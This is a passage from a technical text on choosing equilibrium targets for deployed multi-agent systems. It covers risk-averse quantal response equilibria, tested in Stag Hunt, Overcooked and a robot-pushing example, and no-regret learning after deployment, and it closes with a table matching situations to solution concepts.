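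Small errors in the estimated payoffs also change the RQE only slightly, but they can change a Nash equilibrium a lot. If two players get 1 when both choose $a$ and $\alpha$ when both choose $b$, a standard rule that selects the better equilibrium switches from $a$ to $b$ as soon as the estimate of $\alpha$ passes 1.

Gonzales and colleagues tested the method on a grid-world Stag Hunt and on the kitchen game Overcooked. In Stag Hunt, the least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and reached a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hare and reached about 20. An erratic partner hardly affected the hare hunters, but a pair of stag hunters would have to lose about two thirds of its return before doing worse than a hare-hunting pair.

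The results were better in Overcooked, where the partner sometimes repeated one fixed action instead of following its trained policy. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return when the partner had a 30% chance of doing this at each step. Agents trained for Nash equilibrium, agents with randomness but no risk aversion, and the least risk-averse agents all kept under 40%. When paired with a Nash-trained partner, moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as the partner, but this does not show that the pair did better as a team.

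Anyone reusing these settings should note that a larger $\tau$ means more risk aversion in the paper's theory and less in its experiments.

Risk aversion can also improve cooperation. In an example from Qu and colleagues, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away. Each robot's loss is half the square of the remaining distance plus half the square of its own push. Without risk aversion, each pushes 1/3 and leaves part of the work to the other, so on average the object stops a third of the way short. When $\tau\epsilon=1$, each pushes 0.4, which is the best possible outcome for the pair. When $\tau\epsilon=1.8$, each pushes 0.48 and is worse off than without risk aversion.

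A partner does the most harm here by not pushing, so a risk-averse robot does more of the pushing itself. Qu and colleagues prove that, in symmetric two-player games with a shared reward and private costs, enough risk aversion rules out any given level of free-riding. In their experiments, agents trained to be risk-averse also cooperated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a standard method.

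Risk aversion therefore helps when partners may do too little, and hurts when the best outcome depends on trusting them, as in Stag Hunt. It suits partners who are unfamiliar but not hostile. A team should try several values of $\tau$.

### Learning after deployment

A frozen policy has to work with players it did not train with. Morrill and colleagues suggest instead deploying a learner that keeps adapting. They call it hindsight rational if its average regret approaches zero over the rounds it plays. Hedge's regret bound holds for any sequence of payoffs, so the other players do not have to be rational, familiar or cooperative.

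Such a learner also earns at least its security value on average, up to the regret bound, for the same reason a player in a CCE does. Unlike a maximin policy, it can also take advantage of friendlier opponents. In Chicken, it eventually earns about 7 against a driver who always swerves and about 2 against one who always goes straight.

But these are averages over many rounds. If the learning rate is set for the 6,793 rounds that Hedge needs in Chicken, a learner facing a driver who always goes straight would crash about 85 times before it reliably gave way. Those crashes lower its average payoff by only 0.025 per round, so the guarantee holds. Over 100 rounds, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.41 per round. For a single encounter it allows 4.1, which is more than the security value of 2, so it guarantees nothing.

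The rounds can involve different partners, though. A fleet of cars that pools its experience can learn how strangers usually drive even if it meets each one only once.

Regret also leaves out how the others would have reacted to different behaviour. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, suppose the partner copies whatever the learner did in the previous round. Given the partner's actual moves, defecting would have earned more than cooperating in every round, so a learner with vanishing regret ends up defecting almost every time. It averages about 1 per round, whereas always cooperating would have earned 2.

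In games with several steps, the guarantee also depends on which deviations the regret covers. Morrill and colleagues compare the agent to a driver who receives route recommendations. The driver can deviate by ignoring them from some point in the city onwards, by ignoring them at a single junction and then following them again, or by ignoring them until reaching a particular area. No kind of deviation that is practical to compute covers all the others. Standard policy-gradient training is linked to regret for changes at a single decision, and low regret of that kind does not rule out large gains from changing the whole route.

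A deployed learner may also adapt too slowly when the agents around it change, because it still gives weight to old payoffs, as in Diamond in the Rough. Reducing that weight helps, but leaves the learner with less data to average over. Learning after deployment is therefore best for frequent, low-stakes interactions where the agent soon sees the results of its choices.

### Which target to use

| Situation | Target | What the agent can rely on | What to check |
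|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares a device that keeps recommendations private | A CE that uses only rationalizable actions | No gain from disobeying while the others obey | What the agent does when the signal fails |
| Everyone shares a device and cannot override it | A CCE that uses only rationalizable actions | No gain from refusing the device in advance | Whether owners can retrain or override their agents |
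| The same partners, but no device | The marginal policies if the game passes a structural test, otherwise a Nash equilibrium, or an RQE if training cannot find one | No gain from changing alone, which for an RQE refers to the risk-adjusted objective | The gains of a new best response against the separate policies |
| Unknown partners who are not hostile | An RQE | A lower bound on payoff that weakens as partners depart from training behaviour | Scores with partners that other methods trained, for several values of $\tau$ |
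| Hostile opponents | Maximin play | The security value against anyone | Results against an opponent trained to exploit the agent |
| Many low-stakes rounds with quick feedback | A no-regret learner that goes on adapting | An average close to that of the best fixed action in hindsight | Early losses, and whether the others react to the agent's choices |
| A single encounter | Maximin play if the worst outcome is unacceptable, otherwise an RQE | The security value, or the RQE's lower bound | How bad the worst outcome is, since regret bounds say nothing here |
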